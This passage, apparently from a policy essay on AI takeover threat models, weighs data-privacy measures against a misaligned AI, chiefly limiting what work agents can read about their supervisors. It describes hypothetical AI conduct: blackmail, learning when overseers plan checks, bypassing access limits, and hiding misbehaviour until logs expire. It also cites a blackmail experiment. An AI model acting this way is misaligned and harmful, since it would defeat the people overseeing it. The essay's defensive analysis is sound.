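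| Restricting what AI agents read at work | Current private messages | Immediately | Less useful agents |

**Protecting key people.** Buterin argues that if everything important happens within one election cycle, the priority is to protect the people who make the decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. He wants them to have AI assistants that help them resist manipulation. Kokotajlo replies that by then there may be no trustworthy AI capable enough for the job. Removing these people's details from data brokers' files doesn't require such an AI. If removal cost $1,000 a person (an invented figure), covering 5,000 people would cost $5 million.

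This protection would be incomplete, because brokers copy from one another and relatives' files can reveal the same address. A missing file could also hint at a person's role, just as a missing personnel record could mark a diplomat as a spy. Covering everyone at an AI company or government agency would therefore be safer than covering only the people who could shut a system down. Officials' votes and financial interests should stay public even though an AI can read them, because voters need this information to hold officials to account.

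Banning the sale of precise location data would take relatively little from an AI without human help, because it can't follow anyone home. The ban would do more to protect people from stalkers, foreign armies, and an AI that already had human collaborators. It would also cause fairly little disruption, since even a navigation app, which needs a user's exact position, can use that data without selling it.

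If a company collects data at a steady rate, keeping it for one year instead of ten removes about 90 percent of what a thief could find. Companies should keep logs of AI agents' actions longer, however, because investigators may need them to trace misbehavior that began months earlier. These logs can include private messages that the agents have read, so companies should store them where the agents can't reach them.

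**Restricting what agents read at work** probably gives the greatest reduction in risk for its cost. A company can change an agent's permissions without waiting for a new law, and the restriction works immediately, no matter how much old data is already circulating. It also protects better information than data brokers sell. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, everything the model needed for its threat came from company email.

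The easiest first step is to limit agents' access to data about the people who supervise them. An agent that answers billing questions needs customers' accounts but not the security team's messages, and an agent that schedules meetings needs calendars but not ten years of email. These limits would make it harder for an agent to learn who suspected it or when they planned to check its work. The agent might be able to bypass them, but doing so would give its supervisors something suspicious to notice.

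Restricting what agents can read is difficult mainly because they are more useful when they can read more. A company that gives its agents every file may get more work out of them than a cautious competitor, and employees may grant extra access rather than approve one request after another. The restriction also does little to protect people outside the company. If the commission agent lost access to its own company's email, it could still read everything the five commissioners had said in public.

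### When limiting data would not help

If an AI could gain power without knowing anything private about particular people, *m* would be close to zero and these measures would do little to reduce the risk. This could happen if the AI relied mainly on new technology, or if people voluntarily put it in charge because it was profitable, as predicted in the MIRI essay.

*e* would be close to zero if the AI could steal whatever data it needed undetected, or if it arrived before existing records became outdated. Restricting agents' access does not depend on old records becoming outdated, but it would fail if companies granted so many exceptions that agents could read nearly everything.

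Badly designed limits could even make a takeover more likely. If a privacy law required companies to delete AI agents' logs after 30 days, and an agent hid its early misbehavior for longer than that, the company would delete the evidence before discovering the misbehavior.
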